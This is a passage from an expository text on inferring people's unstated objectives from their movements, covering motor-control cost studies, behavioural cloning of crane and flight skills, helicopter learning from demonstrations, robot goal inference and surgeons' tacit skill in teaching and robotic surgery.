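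It is also risky to add a cost whenever the existing ones fail to explain the behavior. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* describes an experiment in which the stated goal was to end up as close to the target as possible, but something else also seemed to influence participants. The researchers therefore assumed a second cost, for moving away from the originally planned endpoint, perhaps because replanning takes effort. This could well be an unstated objective, but the data that prompted the researchers to add the cost can't also serve as independent evidence for it.

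The best reply to the objection is to fit the cost in one condition and use it, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. Berret and colleagues did some of this and found that their mixture also accurately predicted reaches to specified points. But they also suggest that the weights may vary with the starting posture, and that people probably care less about energy when jumping as high as they can. Both ideas are reasonable, but they make the theory unfalsifiable unless the observer says beforehand how the weights will change. Their proposal that the brain might keep each cost's share of the total constant does meet this condition, because it would determine how the weights must change from one posture to the next.

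### The penalty for a miss

Research on aiming offers a clearer example of carrying a cost over to a new task. In 2004, to measure the penalty people implicitly attach to errors of different sizes, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert skewed the errors in a pointing task and observed how people shifted their aim. Symmetrical errors would have revealed little about the penalty, because under almost any sensible one people should aim straight at the target.

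Suppose a shot lands 1 cm to the left of the aim 80% of the time and 4 cm to the right the other 20%. The errors average zero, so someone who wants to minimise the average squared error should aim at the target. Someone who wants to minimise the average distance should aim 1 cm to the right, so that four shots in five land exactly on target. If the penalty is

|error|ᵖ

with p between 1 and 2, the best aim lies between those two points. For p = 1.67 it is 0.44 cm to the right.

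Körding and Wolpert obtained an exponent of 1.67, so people penalised large errors more than in proportion to their size, but less than squaring would imply. An upside-down bell curve also fitted the data well. Its penalty levels off, so a very wide miss is hardly worse than a moderately wide one.

Distinguishing the two curves requires larger errors. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, had 24 people follow a moving line with a cursor that they controlled through electrical signals from their forearm muscles. This is much harder to do precisely than pointing, and the typical error was about 1 cm even without added noise, compared with 0.025 cm in the earlier experiment. Both curves again fitted about equally well. The power curve's exponent p was 1.69, nearly the same as before, while the bell curve's width rose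 from 2 cm to 17 cm.

This counts against a fixed bell curve, which would have been almost flat for the largest errors, but people could still be using a bell curve that they stretch to suit the errors they are used to. A power curve's exponent has no units, so the curve predicts the same behaviour at every scale. People who judge each error relative to the usual size would therefore also produce a stable exponent. Sensinger and colleagues conclude that people scale their penalty to the range of errors they face.

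### Moving the cheapest step rate

Researchers have known for decades that, at a given speed, people tend to choose a step rate that uses little energy. Walkers may be trying to save energy, but the rate could also be a habit from childhood, or evolution could have shaped human legs so that the most comfortable rate happens to be efficient. All these explanations fit ordinary walking, so recording more of it would not help researchers choose between them.

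In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (2015), Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues changed which step rate used the least energy. Participants walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second while wearing a robotic exoskeleton, a pair of motorised braces that resisted knee motion. Each participant had one day when the resistance grew as they stepped faster and another when it grew as they stepped more slowly, in random order.

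To see how this moves the optimum, let x be the percentage by which a walker departs from her usual step rate, and suppose that departing in either direction raises the energy cost by kx². Resistance that grows with step rate adds roughly bx. The sum

kx² + bx

is lowest at x = −b/2k, a little below the usual rate. The resistance itself keeps falling as she steps even more slowly, so someone who wanted only to minimise the force on her legs would slow down further than someone who wanted to save energy.

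In each session, people first walked for 12 minutes with the motors off and settled at about 1.8 steps per second. Selinger and colleagues then switched the motors on for another 12 minutes. On average, people didn't change their step rate, even though a small adjustment would have saved energy.

For the next 15 minutes, participants tried out fast and slow steps, sometimes as they liked and sometimes in time with a metronome. When they could choose their own rate again, they immediately moved towards the new optimum. The metronome then held them for six minutes at a time at 10% above or below their original rate, and each time it stopped they returned to the new optimum. By the end they were taking 5.7% fewer steps a minute (about six) when fast stepping took extra energy, and 6.9% more (about seven) when slow stepping did.

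Selinger and colleagues measured energy use from people's breathing at a range of step rates. When fast stepping took extra energy, people used 8.1% less energy at their new rate than at their original one; when slow stepping did, they used 4.0% less. Stepping slightly faster or slower than the new rate did not reduce energy use further.

This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to recorded movement. Berret and colleagues chose their weights after seeing how people reached. Here the energy hypothesis had no weights to adjust, and the breathing measurements located the optimum independently of what people chose. A fixed habit would have produced no change in either condition. Fatigue or discomfort from the braces might have made people slow down or speed up, but would not easily explain why they slowed down on one day and sped up on the other. Nor were they minimising resistance, because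 when the metronome had held them at a low-resistance rate and then stopped, they moved back to the rate that used least energy, even though the resistance there was higher.

Selinger and colleagues point out that a rival objective can explain these results only if it predicts changes in the same directions and of about the same size. Stability or accuracy would do that only by coincidence. A feeling of exertion that rises and falls with energy use probably would, and this experiment can't separate it from energy use itself. The result also doesn't confirm the energy term in the reaching study, because that term counted mechanical work at the joints. The breathing measurements also include energy that muscles use without doing such work, as when they hold an arm still.

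The first 12 minutes with the motors on, taken alone, would have suggested that people do not try to save energy when they walk. Step rate normally varied by only about 1% from step to step, which may have been too little for people to discover that another rate used less energy. Alternatively, people may need to experience the lower-energy rate itself before they adopt it. Donelan's laboratory, which ran the experiment, has since used the same design in further studies and says that people reliably come to minimise energy in it.

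People also kept to the new step rate for minutes after the motors went off at the end, although their original rate again used the least energy. An observer who recorded only those minutes, and assumed the walkers were behaving optimally, would infer the wrong objective. Selinger and colleagues think people had learned to predict which rate would use the least energy and were still relying on that prediction. The speed of the earlier adjustments supports this. After the metronome stopped, people passed their original rate on the way to the new one in less than ten seconds, probably too fast to be a response to the body's known sensors of energy use.

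It is less clear how much the walkers were aware of, because Selinger and colleagues do not report asking them. Probably no one could have estimated a saving of 4%, but some may have noticed while exploring that certain step rates felt easier, and then deliberately chosen those. To test awareness, researchers would have to question people immediately after the adjustment, as happened with the ball catchers, and ask whether they had changed their step rate and what had felt different.

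## Crane operators and helicopter pilots whose runs fall short of what they intend

The walkers in the exoskeleton reached the step rate that used the least energy, so their final behaviour showed their aim. Crane drivers trying to set a container down without any swing usually fall short, as do pilots trying to fly a perfectly round loop, and their errors differ each time. To learn what they intended, an observer has to infer a course that may not appear in any of the recordings. Researchers tried this with cranes and flight simulators in the 1990s, and with aerobatic helicopters in 2008.

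### Programs written from behaviour

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, led the programme that produced the early work. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, start from the premise that people ordinarily cannot communicate their real-time control skills. They propose that a computer can extract rules from an expert's recorded actions, and that these rules can serve as the description the expert cannot give. Michie called this method behavioural cloning. It produces a policy, called the clone.

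*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) gives an example of how hard such skills are to write down. Eight students learned to bring a simulated cart to the middle of a track while balancing a pole hinged to it. They could only push left or right with a fixed force. Four moving bars showed the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole, but nobody told the students what the bars meant. Two students who had succeeded at least once in 150 attempts then tried to turn their skill into a computer program. After about a week, they had written numerous versions, typically about 30 lines long, but none could complete the task. Yet a one-line formula can complete it by pushing in the direction given by the sign of a weighted sum of the four numbers.

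The students said some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of. They also said they had relied on how long a bar had been moving in one direction, while the program could use only the current values. They evidently knew about this second influence, since they described it. As with the box packers and their formal language, part of the failure came from the language the students had to write in.

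### Learning to fly

*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) applied behavioural cloning to a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, from take-off to landing. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged the new setting and the aircraft's state, such as its speed, altitude and heading. The researchers divided the plan into seven stages, and a learning program built a separate decision tree for each combination of pilot, stage and control.

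A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. The program finds the question that best separates the recorded examples by action, such as whether the nose is more than 5 degrees above the horizon, then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. Finally, it prunes branches that are based on too few examples. Sammut and colleagues converted the trees into an autopilot and had it fly the plan.

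Pruning helps explain how a clone can fly more steadily than the person who trained it, which Michie and his colleagues called the clean-up effect. Suppose that in one situation a pilot pushed the stick forward 45 times and, through inattention, pulled it back five times. A pruned tree would push it forward every time. According to Bratko, clones had occasionally surpassed their trainers in every task researchers had tried, including piloting, pole balancing and operating cranes.

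Such a clone may succeed without capturing what the trainer was trying to do. Andrej Zalar, one of the two students who had tried to write a program, later gave a learning program two runs that he had performed with special care. The learning program produced several controllers that worked, but the one that Bratko examined changed the direction of the push about five times as often as Zalar did, and the resulting motion looked more like that of the textbook formula than like his.

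Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, say that typically well under half of the clones worked at all, and that small changes to the task could make the others fail. A tree can draw only on situations that its trainer encountered. If a small error takes the clone somewhere the trainer never went, the tree still returns an action, but one based on examples from different situations, so the error may grow. A pilot can steer back because she knows where she wants to be, whereas the tree has no representation of where the flight should go.

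In the later paper *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut had their program learn a pilot's goal settings separately from the skill of achieving them. The program could then reuse what it had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres.

### What crane operators said and did

The crane studies used a simulator based on the container cranes in the Slovenian port of Koper. The load hangs by a rope from a trolley on a track, and the operator controls the forces on the trolley and the rope. The trolley has to travel 60 metres while the rope lengthens from 20 metres to 32. The hard part is stopping the load from swinging at the end.

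*Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes how six volunteers learned the task over 200 attempts each, or roughly eight to ten hours. They too saw only bars and did not know that they were operating a crane. To succeed, they had to bring six bars into their target zones within three minutes and keep them there for eight seconds. All six succeeded, but in different styles. Some accelerated hard and then had to damp a large swing, while others moved slowly to avoid the swing.

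In 1994, Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko asked crane operators to describe their skill well enough to teach a beginner or write a control program. Bratko reports that attempts to use these instructions never succeeded. One operator gave exact figures for the force on the trolley, 6000 and 5500, but described when to apply them with phrases like "a little before the next minimum". Bratko concludes that the operators did not know exactly what they were doing. Urbančič adds that people's descriptions of a skill can even contradict recordings of their performance.

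Bratko's conclusion goes further than his example supports. An operator might recognise the right moment without being able to put a number on it, in which case he is aware of what he knows but can't articulate it. Verbal advice also helped some of the volunteers. After their 200 attempts, Urbančič had them compare strategies and then gave them another 50. Two improved significantly. One cut his best time from 75.64 seconds to 56.84 and his average from 136.77 to 120.20, and he credited a single number he hadn't known before. Another volunteer, who had no consistent strategy, only became confused. Nobody did the extra 50 attempts without the discussion, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

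The operators spoke of things rising, falling and nearing a turning point, so Bratko went back to Zalar's pole-balancing runs and replaced each measurement with its sign (positive, zero or negative). He also added the direction of the previous push and removed the moments when nothing had changed, which left about 100 of the original 999.

A learning program turned these into a tree that amounts to a simple rule. Zalar pushed left while the pole was rotating left and kept pushing left as it swung back, until it was about upright. He then did the same on the other side. This made the pole rock back and forth, and he could make the cart drift in the direction he wanted by switching a little earlier or later on one side.

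The tree does not include the cart's position, although the point of the task was to bring the cart to the middle. Zalar's responses to the position were too irregular, so the program pruned them as noise. Pruning treats regular behaviour as the strategy and irregular behaviour as error, and here it discarded an aim that Zalar had.

### Finding the subgoals

Suc and Bratko (1997), in *Skill Reconstruction as Induction of LQ Controllers with Subgoals*, looked for the intermediate states an operator was trying to reach. LQ stands for linear-quadratic. If a machine responds in proportion to its controls, and the cost is the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort, then the best action is proportional to the distance that remains. For a trolley on a track, a simplified version is

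push = K × (target − position)

An engineer normally calculates the push needed to reach a known target, and an observer can use the same relationship to infer the target from the push.

Suppose K is 0.5 and a recording shows pushes of 15, 10 and 5 as the trolley passes 10, 20 and 30 metres. The first push implies a target of 10 + 15/0.5 = 40 metres, and the other two imply the same target. At 36 metres the push jumps to 12, which implies a target of 60 metres. The operator was apparently steering first for 40 metres and then for 60, even though the trolley never stopped at 40.

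The inferred target depends on K. If the observer had assumed a K of 0.25, the first three pushes would have implied targets of 70, 60 and 50 metres, as if the operator's target were moving back towards the trolley. That makes 0.5 look more plausible, but only if operators tend to keep the same target for a while. With a real crane, the observer also has to learn how the machine responds before inferring anything about the operator.

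In their 1999 paper, Suc and Bratko replaced the separate subgoals with one that changes continuously. From a run by the fastest of their six operators, a program derived the trolley speed that he seemed to want at each point:

desired speed = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050φ

X is the position of the trolley and φ is the angle of the rope. When the load hangs straight down, the desired speed is 0.9 metres per second at the start, peaks at about 2.0 near 25 metres, and falls to about zero at 60 metres. The last term makes the trolley speed up as the angle increases and slow down as it decreases, which reduces the swing. A separate model of the crane then determines the forces that will bring the speed and rope length closest to their desired values at the next moment.

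Suc and Bratko tested whether the exact numbers mattered. They kept only the shape of the rule, in which speed rises and then falls along the track and always rises with the rope angle, and filled in the rest with 90 sets of random curves. Controllers built from 75 of these sets completed the task within three minutes. Clones in the form of trees usually fail when the starting conditions change, but these controllers succeeded in 162 of 180 runs with new starting positions and rope angles.

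The researchers then restricted the curves using what they knew about the task, including a requirement to travel fast when far from the goal. All 180 resulting controllers succeeded. They took 48 seconds on average, compared with 51 for the best human run. One finished in 38 seconds, although the run it was based on had taken 72.

This is a much larger improvement than removing a few slips, but part of it came from the researchers' own requirement to travel fast. They also corrected the rule for the rope. The version derived from the recording would have left the rope at 30.7 metres, so they added 1.3 to bring it to the required 32. That was sensible, since they wanted a working controller and knew the goal. An observer who didn't know the goal would have had no reason to make the correction, and would have reported that the operator was aiming for 30.7 metres.

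### The path behind several flights

The crane researchers usually worked from one run at a time. Adam Coates, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng combined several runs to teach a radio-controlled helicopter aerobatics in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008). An autopilot needs a path to follow, and it is very hard to write down a helicopter's intended position, tilt and speed at every instant of a flip. Their expert pilot could fly the manoeuvres, but his flights differed from one another and none was quite what he intended.

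Coates and colleagues treated the intended path as a hidden sequence of states, z₁, z₂ and so on, and each flight as a noisy copy of it that could run fast in some places and slow in others:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + noise

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + noise

In the first line, f is a rough model of helicopter physics, so each state on the intended path has to follow plausibly from the one before. In the second, yⱼ is the j-th recorded moment of a flight, and τ(j) is the corresponding moment of the intended path.

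The observer starts out knowing neither the path nor how each flight lines up with it, but knowing either would make the other easier to estimate. The algorithm therefore begins with a guess and alternates between two steps until the answer settles. One step matches the flights to the current estimate of the path, and the other re-estimates the path, mostly by averaging the aligned flights.

Suppose a pilot tries three times to hop up and come straight back down, and the observer records the height in metres once a second:

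| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Run C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 | 0 |
| Aligned estimate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average is a long, low hump unlike any of the runs. A better method starts with run B as the first guess at the intended path. Compared second by second, run A differs from run B at two points, and the squared differences add up to 7² + 11² = 170. If the observer stretches the start of run A and compresses the end, its peak lines up with run B's and the total falls to (11 − 7)² = 16. For run C, alignment reduces the total from 265 to 1. The aligned peaks average 10 metres, and the averaged path becomes the new guess. Aligning the runs with it gives the same matches as before, so the process stops. The result is a sharp hop that peaks at 10 metres,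 although none of the three runs peaked at that height.

The real algorithm works with the helicopter's full motion. It estimates how noisy the recordings are and allows for slow drift in each flight's position, because the pilot found it hard to keep the helicopter in one place during a manoeuvre. The researchers could also give the algorithm what they already knew about a manoeuvre.

Coates and colleagues report that the autonomous helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. It flew the first autonomous loops and "tic-tocs", in which the helicopter rocks back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. It also flew a complete airshow. The inferred loops were rounder and more alike than the pilot's, although the algorithm had no specification of how round a loop should be.

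That is good evidence that the algorithm had found something closer to the pilot's intention than any of his flights. The quality of the flying is weaker evidence, because the autopilot had a better model of the helicopter as well as a better path. Aligning the flights had let the researchers see where their model made the same error each time and correct it for that part of the manoeuvre. A more direct test would be to show the pilot simulations of the inferred path and of slightly altered ones, and ask him which he had meant to fly.

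### Errors that every run shares

Combining runs removes only the errors that differ between them. Each recorded height is the sum of three things:

recorded = intended + shared error + error of that run

As the number of runs grows, the last term averages out and the shared error remains. Suppose the pilot in the example wanted to reach 12 metres but always eased off too early and fell about two metres short. The observer would see the same three runs and still report an intended height of 10 metres, and more flights would make the observer more confident in that wrong answer.

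An observer who knows that a loop should lie in a vertical plane can conclude that a sideways lean is an error, even if it appears in every flight. But such outside knowledge covers only the parts of the objective that somebody can already state, so it cannot help the observer decide whether a regular feature of the flights is an unstated objective.

The operator's control inputs can also help distinguish the intended target from the position the machine reaches. Suppose friction always stops the trolley at 58 metres while the operator is still pushing with a force of 1. With K at 0.5, that push implies a target of 60 metres, whereas the positions alone suggest 58. This would not help if the operator had misread the scale and was steering for 58.

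The observer could also change the conditions, as Selinger and colleagues did with the exoskeleton. If the pilot flies a more powerful helicopter and the hop rises to 12 metres, the first helicopter probably limited the height. If he adjusts his controls so that the hop still peaks at 10 metres, he probably wants 10, although he could be misjudging height in the same way on both machines. Such errors are especially common among apprentices, who may all have learned the same mistake.

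### Explaining a demonstration with a short program

Behavioural cloning is now the dominant way to teach robots to handle objects, and engineers have also used it to train surgical robots. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, point out that it typically needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and can still fail when the layout or the objects change slightly, much as the early clones did. They instead infer a short computer program that describes the demonstrator's goal, such as putting the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. The robot then works out how to achieve that goal in a new scene.

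A vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, takes one to three demonstrations and proposes several candidate programs. A planning system then scores each program by how reasonable the demonstrator's behaviour would have been if the program had described their aim. The model uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the cycle repeats.

The scoring uses the noisy-rational model twice, once for the choice of plan and once for the details of carrying it out. To judge a plan, the planner samples many ways of executing it and calculates

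F = −(1/β) × ln(average of exp(−β × cost))

with impossible attempts counting as zero in the average. Suppose that β is 1 and the planner samples ten ways of executing each of two plans. In the first plan all ten work, at a cost of 2 each. In the second, one works at a cost of 1 and the other nine are impossible. F is 2.0 for the first plan and 3.3 for the second, so the model expects the demonstrator to choose the first about 79% of the time, even though the second includes the cheapest single option. Zandonati and colleagues think that people also prefer plans that are hard to get wrong.

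The planner also considers plans that the demonstrator could have used but did not. A more direct route must have been available for a detour past the sink to suggest that the demonstrator wanted to go there.

The method also favours aims that explain otherwise surprising details. If only 5% of the sensible ways of putting a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout, one upright demonstration favours "keep it upright" over no such rule by a factor of 20, and three favour it by a factor of 8,000. The box-packing algorithm tested its rules in a similar way, but compared people's boxes with objects scattered at random. It is better to compare a demonstration with other competent ways of doing the task, because far fewer rules will then pass merely as a result of the person's competence.

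Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks in which an agent slid shapes around a table. They compared it with a version in which the vision-language model had to refine its own proposals without any scores from the planner. The figures show how often the inferred program led to the right result in a new scene:

| Type of task | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
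| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

The standard errors in the last row are about four percentage points each, so that difference could be due to chance, but the difference for spatial tasks with three demonstrations is far too large for that. People who watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote down what they thought the task was did better than the program's first choice, though they were far from perfect. The program matched them when the researchers counted its five best guesses against each person's one.

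They also tried four sorting and tidying tasks with a real robot arm, which a person operated by remote control for the demonstrations. The method identified the right aim for three of the four tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three, while none of the stripped-down versions identified any. The behaviour it planned for new scenes was correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, it was correct 10% of the time after three. These percentages do not include failures of the physical robot, which often missed or dropped things. Four tasks is a small sample, and the researchers could put the aim of every one into a sentence. The results therefore show that the method can recover unsaid objectives, but not that it can recover ones the demonstrator is unaware of.

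The method is less suited to people who fall short of what they intend. It can handle a demonstrator who puts the mug down in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster. But it rules out any aim that the demonstration did not achieve, so if the mug hovers over the coaster and never lands on it, the aim of putting it there gets a likelihood of zero. Zandonati and colleagues call this a fairly strong assumption and accept it because it makes the calculation much faster. Young children do not seem to need this assumption. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart, and most of them pulled it apart when they were handed it.

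## What surgeons leave out when they teach and what their movements show

Surgeons in teaching hospitals regularly talk trainees through operations, whereas few crane operators or pilots explain their work so often. If practice at explaining were enough to put a manual skill into words, these surgeons should be able to describe theirs. Some researchers have tested this by comparing what surgeons say while teaching with what they say when an interviewer takes them through the same procedure in detail. Others have recorded surgeons' movements and compared them with those of less experienced people.

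### Interviews that take an operation apart

The detailed interview is one of the methods called cognitive task analysis. According to *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, researchers may watch people work, have them think aloud, ask questions that help them remember, or review critical incidents with them. The aim is to record what a person notices and decides as well as what they visibly do. Surgical societies still rely on these interviews to build tests of surgical quality. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, two to four surgeons review videos of an operation and draft a list of its steps and risks to guide the interviews.

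Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, while a junior doctor watched. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, they asked them to describe the procedure again from memory and add anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through the film with each surgeon, asking what they had been deciding at each point.

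From the interviews, the researchers drew up a list of 26 steps, such as getting rid of loops in the bowel, and 16 decisions, such as how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. They then checked how much of the list each surgeon had covered while teaching:

| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
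| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A surgeon "explained" a step by saying how to do it and not just that it had to be done.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them and three other surgeons. They compiled a reference list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions. On average, the experts' teaching left out 71% of the knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The experts explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

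The experts covered 44% of the list when they first described the operation in the interview, without help. Prompting raised this to 66%. The omission figures imply that they had covered about 40% while teaching, so the interview made little difference until the interviewer began asking specific questions.

Both studies had only three experts, all from the University of Southern California. Among the colonoscopists, the share of steps explained ranged from 26% to 50%, so replacing one surgeon could have changed the average substantially. The studies make it believable that experts leave out a lot, but they are not enough to estimate how much surgeons in general leave out.

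### What the prompts bring back

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. With years of practice, the steps of a skill blend together and run without conscious attention, until experts have "literally lost access" to them. But the cricothyrotomy experts can't have lost access to the items they added when prompted, because they were able to describe them. Either they had left those items unsaid, or they couldn't put them into words until a question helped them do so.

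A surgeon who watches herself on film and is asked why she stopped at a particular moment may work out a sensible reason instead of recalling one, as Nisbett and Wilson would suspect. That reason might be excellent teaching material even if it isn't why she stopped.

The way researchers make the list also limits what the percentages can mean. The list includes only what some surgeon managed to say, so anything that all of them do without knowing is missing and does not count as an omission. The percentages compare what surgeons say unprompted with what they say when helped, and neither is a complete account of what they do.

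Unaware knowledge may not explain why the experts left out a third of the cricothyrotomy list even when prompted. Other surgeons contributed to the list, so an expert may have left out an item because he does the operation differently. The colonoscopy list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon might think too obvious to mention, and removing polyps, which is only necessary if there are any. Sullivan and colleagues asked the surgeons to be thorough so that they would not simplify things for a beginner, but a surgeon trying to be thorough can still skip what the beginner can see.

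Most items on these lists are also steps, and a surgeon who forgets to mention a step has not hidden an aim. The decision about how hard to push comes closest to an objective, because it involves weighing progress along the bowel against the risk of injury. A surgeon who never mentions this decision presumably still wants to avoid tearing the bowel, but she has not said how much risk she will accept for how much progress. That tradeoff corresponds to the weights in a reward function.

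A historical project found better evidence of unawareness. *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment* (Kneebone and Woods, 2014) describes how two retired surgical teams re-enacted the removal of a gall bladder through a large incision, as surgeons did it before keyhole surgery. Each team had a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a theatre nurse who had worked together for decades. They operated on a pig's liver and gall bladder inside a silicone abdomen.

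Interviews before the re-enactment had revealed the main stages of the operation but little about how the team worked. During the re-enactment, the surgeons explained more once they had a trainee to teach, though some of their instructions were like "you put your finger in here and do *this*". A nurse would pick up an instrument before the surgeon asked for it and hold it ready for up to two minutes. When the teams watched the film, they repeatedly noticed things they had done without realising it, including passing instruments without being asked.

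They were reporting afterwards, so they may have been aware at the time and then forgotten. Even if they were unaware, it was only of what they were doing. Like the ball catchers, the nurse knew her aim but was no longer aware of how she achieved it. She would surely have agreed that she wanted the surgeon to have the right instrument at the right moment.

### Keeping the hand steady

Interviews can only collect what people can say, so other researchers have started from the movements. Robotic surgery makes this easy. Jarc and Nisky (2015) explain in *Robot-assisted surgery* that the surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view of the patient's insides and moves a pair of handles, and robotic arms move the instruments to match. Researchers can record the handles, the instruments and the view without getting in the surgeon's way.

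Surgeons' experience shows in their movements even in non-surgical tasks. Nisky, Okamura and Hsieh (2014), in *Effects of robotic manipulators on movements of novices and surgeons*, had six experienced robotic surgeons and ten people without medical training make point-to-point hand movements, freehand and through a surgical robot. Everyone was slower with the robot, and the surgeons made smaller errors than the novices.

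A second analysis by the same three researchers looked at how the joints of the arm work together. An arm has more joints than it needs to put the hand in a given place, so an error at one joint can cancel an error at another. Suppose there are only two joints, a shoulder and an elbow, and the hand's error is the sum of their errors in degrees. Here are four reaches each by an imaginary surgeon and an imaginary novice:

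| | Reach 1 | Reach 2 | Reach 3 | Reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's shoulder and elbow | +3, −2 | −3, +2 | +2, −3 | −2, +3 |
| Surgeon's hand | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Novice's shoulder and elbow | +3, +2 | −3, −2 | +2, −3 | −2, +3 |
| Novice's hand | +5 | −5 | −1 | +1 |

Each joint varies by the same amount in both people, but the surgeon's errors mostly cancel. If a and b are the errors at the two joints, the total variation splits into a part that moves the hand and a part that does not:

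a² + b² = (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2

Over the four reaches, the surgeon averages 0.5 of the first kind and 12.5 of the second, while the novice averages 6.5 of each. Researchers call the harmless combinations of joint angles the uncontrolled manifold, because there is no need to control them.

Nisky, Hsieh and Okamura (2014), in *Uncontrolled manifold analysis of arm joint angle variability during robotic teleoperation*, applied this analysis to real arms and found that surgeons coordinated their joints to steady the hand more than novices did. With the robot, surgeons steadied the hand more than they did freehand, while novices steadied it less.

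This kind of analysis gives some evidence about objectives, because people tend to correct the errors that matter to them and leave the rest. Jarc and Nisky connect the result to a theory that the nervous system organises movement this way to perform well with little effort. But the task itself required accurate hand movement, so the novices presumably aimed for accuracy too and were worse at achieving it. The surgeons' extra steadiness with the robot could mean that they care more about precision at a console, but it could equally come from the hours they have spent using one.

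### Quieter wrists

In *Fine Wrist Control as a Marker of Surgical Teleoperation Expertise*, Gale, Shobayashi and colleagues (2026) looked at each joint separately. Nine surgeons, each with more than 250 hours of operating through a robot, and 27 people with no surgical or medical experience moved small cylinders from peg to peg. Coloured lights showed where to put each cylinder and whether to turn it upside down. Trackers on the back, upper arm, forearm and hand recorded how far each joint moved.

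When the cylinder stayed upright, both groups bent their wrists by roughly 10 degrees. When they had to turn it over, the novices bent their wrists through 46.8 degrees on average and the surgeons through 33.3. The novices also moved their wrists further from side to side, through 34.0 degrees compared with the surgeons' 24.7. Both groups rotated the forearm by about 80 degrees. The surgeons took 6.7 seconds to move an inverted cylinder and the novices 9.0.

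Gale and colleagues call these results preliminary. They made 14 comparisons, covering seven joint movements in two kinds of trial, and the two wrist differences had p-values of 0.020 and 0.017. A standard correction for 14 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.004. The instructions also differed slightly. The researchers told everyone that it was easier to turn the forceps over before picking up the cylinder, but told only the surgeons to use whatever method felt natural.

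*Evaluation of Experienced Manipulation Characteristics in Robotic Surgery Using Log Data* (Saito, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2026) found something similar at the instrument end of the robot. Twelve surgeons did four exercises on models using the Japanese robot hinotori. Six had done more than 50 robotic operations and six had done ten or fewer. While sewing a row of stitches, the experienced surgeons typically bent the right-hand instrument's wrist past 40 degrees three times, compared with 16.5 times for the others. The experienced group also finished about a quarter sooner, but that is far too little to explain the difference. However, the statistical analysis treats each surgeon's four attempts as if they came from four different people, so it overstates the certainty of the results.

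Gale and colleagues measured only how far the experts' wrists moved, but they write that the experts "stabilized" their wrists, which sounds deliberate. A surgeon may want a still wrist, or may turn the cylinder correctly the first time and not need the extra movement.

### Speed peaks in 98 prostate operations

In *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 98 real operations to remove the prostate, which 16 surgeons performed with the hinotori robot at a hospital in Kobe. They focused on the stage in which the surgeon sews the bladder to the urethra. The robot logged the position of each hand controller once a second, and the researchers calculated 25 measurements from these positions.

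A surgeon counted as an expert in the study if he or she held a Japanese proctor certificate, which requires at least 40 operations as the main surgeon, a training seminar, and a publication or conference talk. Proctors performed 68 of the operations. The surgeons who performed the rest were also experienced, averaging about 22 years, compared with about 25 for the proctors.

The best single marker of expertise was how often the left hand's speed peaked. A hand speeds up and slows down as it moves from one action to the next, and each local maximum counts as a peak if it stands out enough from the surgeon's usual speed. Proctors averaged 0.087 peaks per second (one every 11.5 seconds) and the others averaged 0.079 (one every 12.7 seconds). This difference is 1.6 times the typical spread between operations within each group, which was about 0.005.

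To see how well such measurements identify experts, Ueki and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen operation by a proctor scores higher than a randomly chosen one by a non-proctor. For example, if three proctor operations have 0.090, 0.086 and 0.080 peaks per second, and two non-proctor operations have 0.082 and 0.075, the proctor's figure is higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUC is then 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

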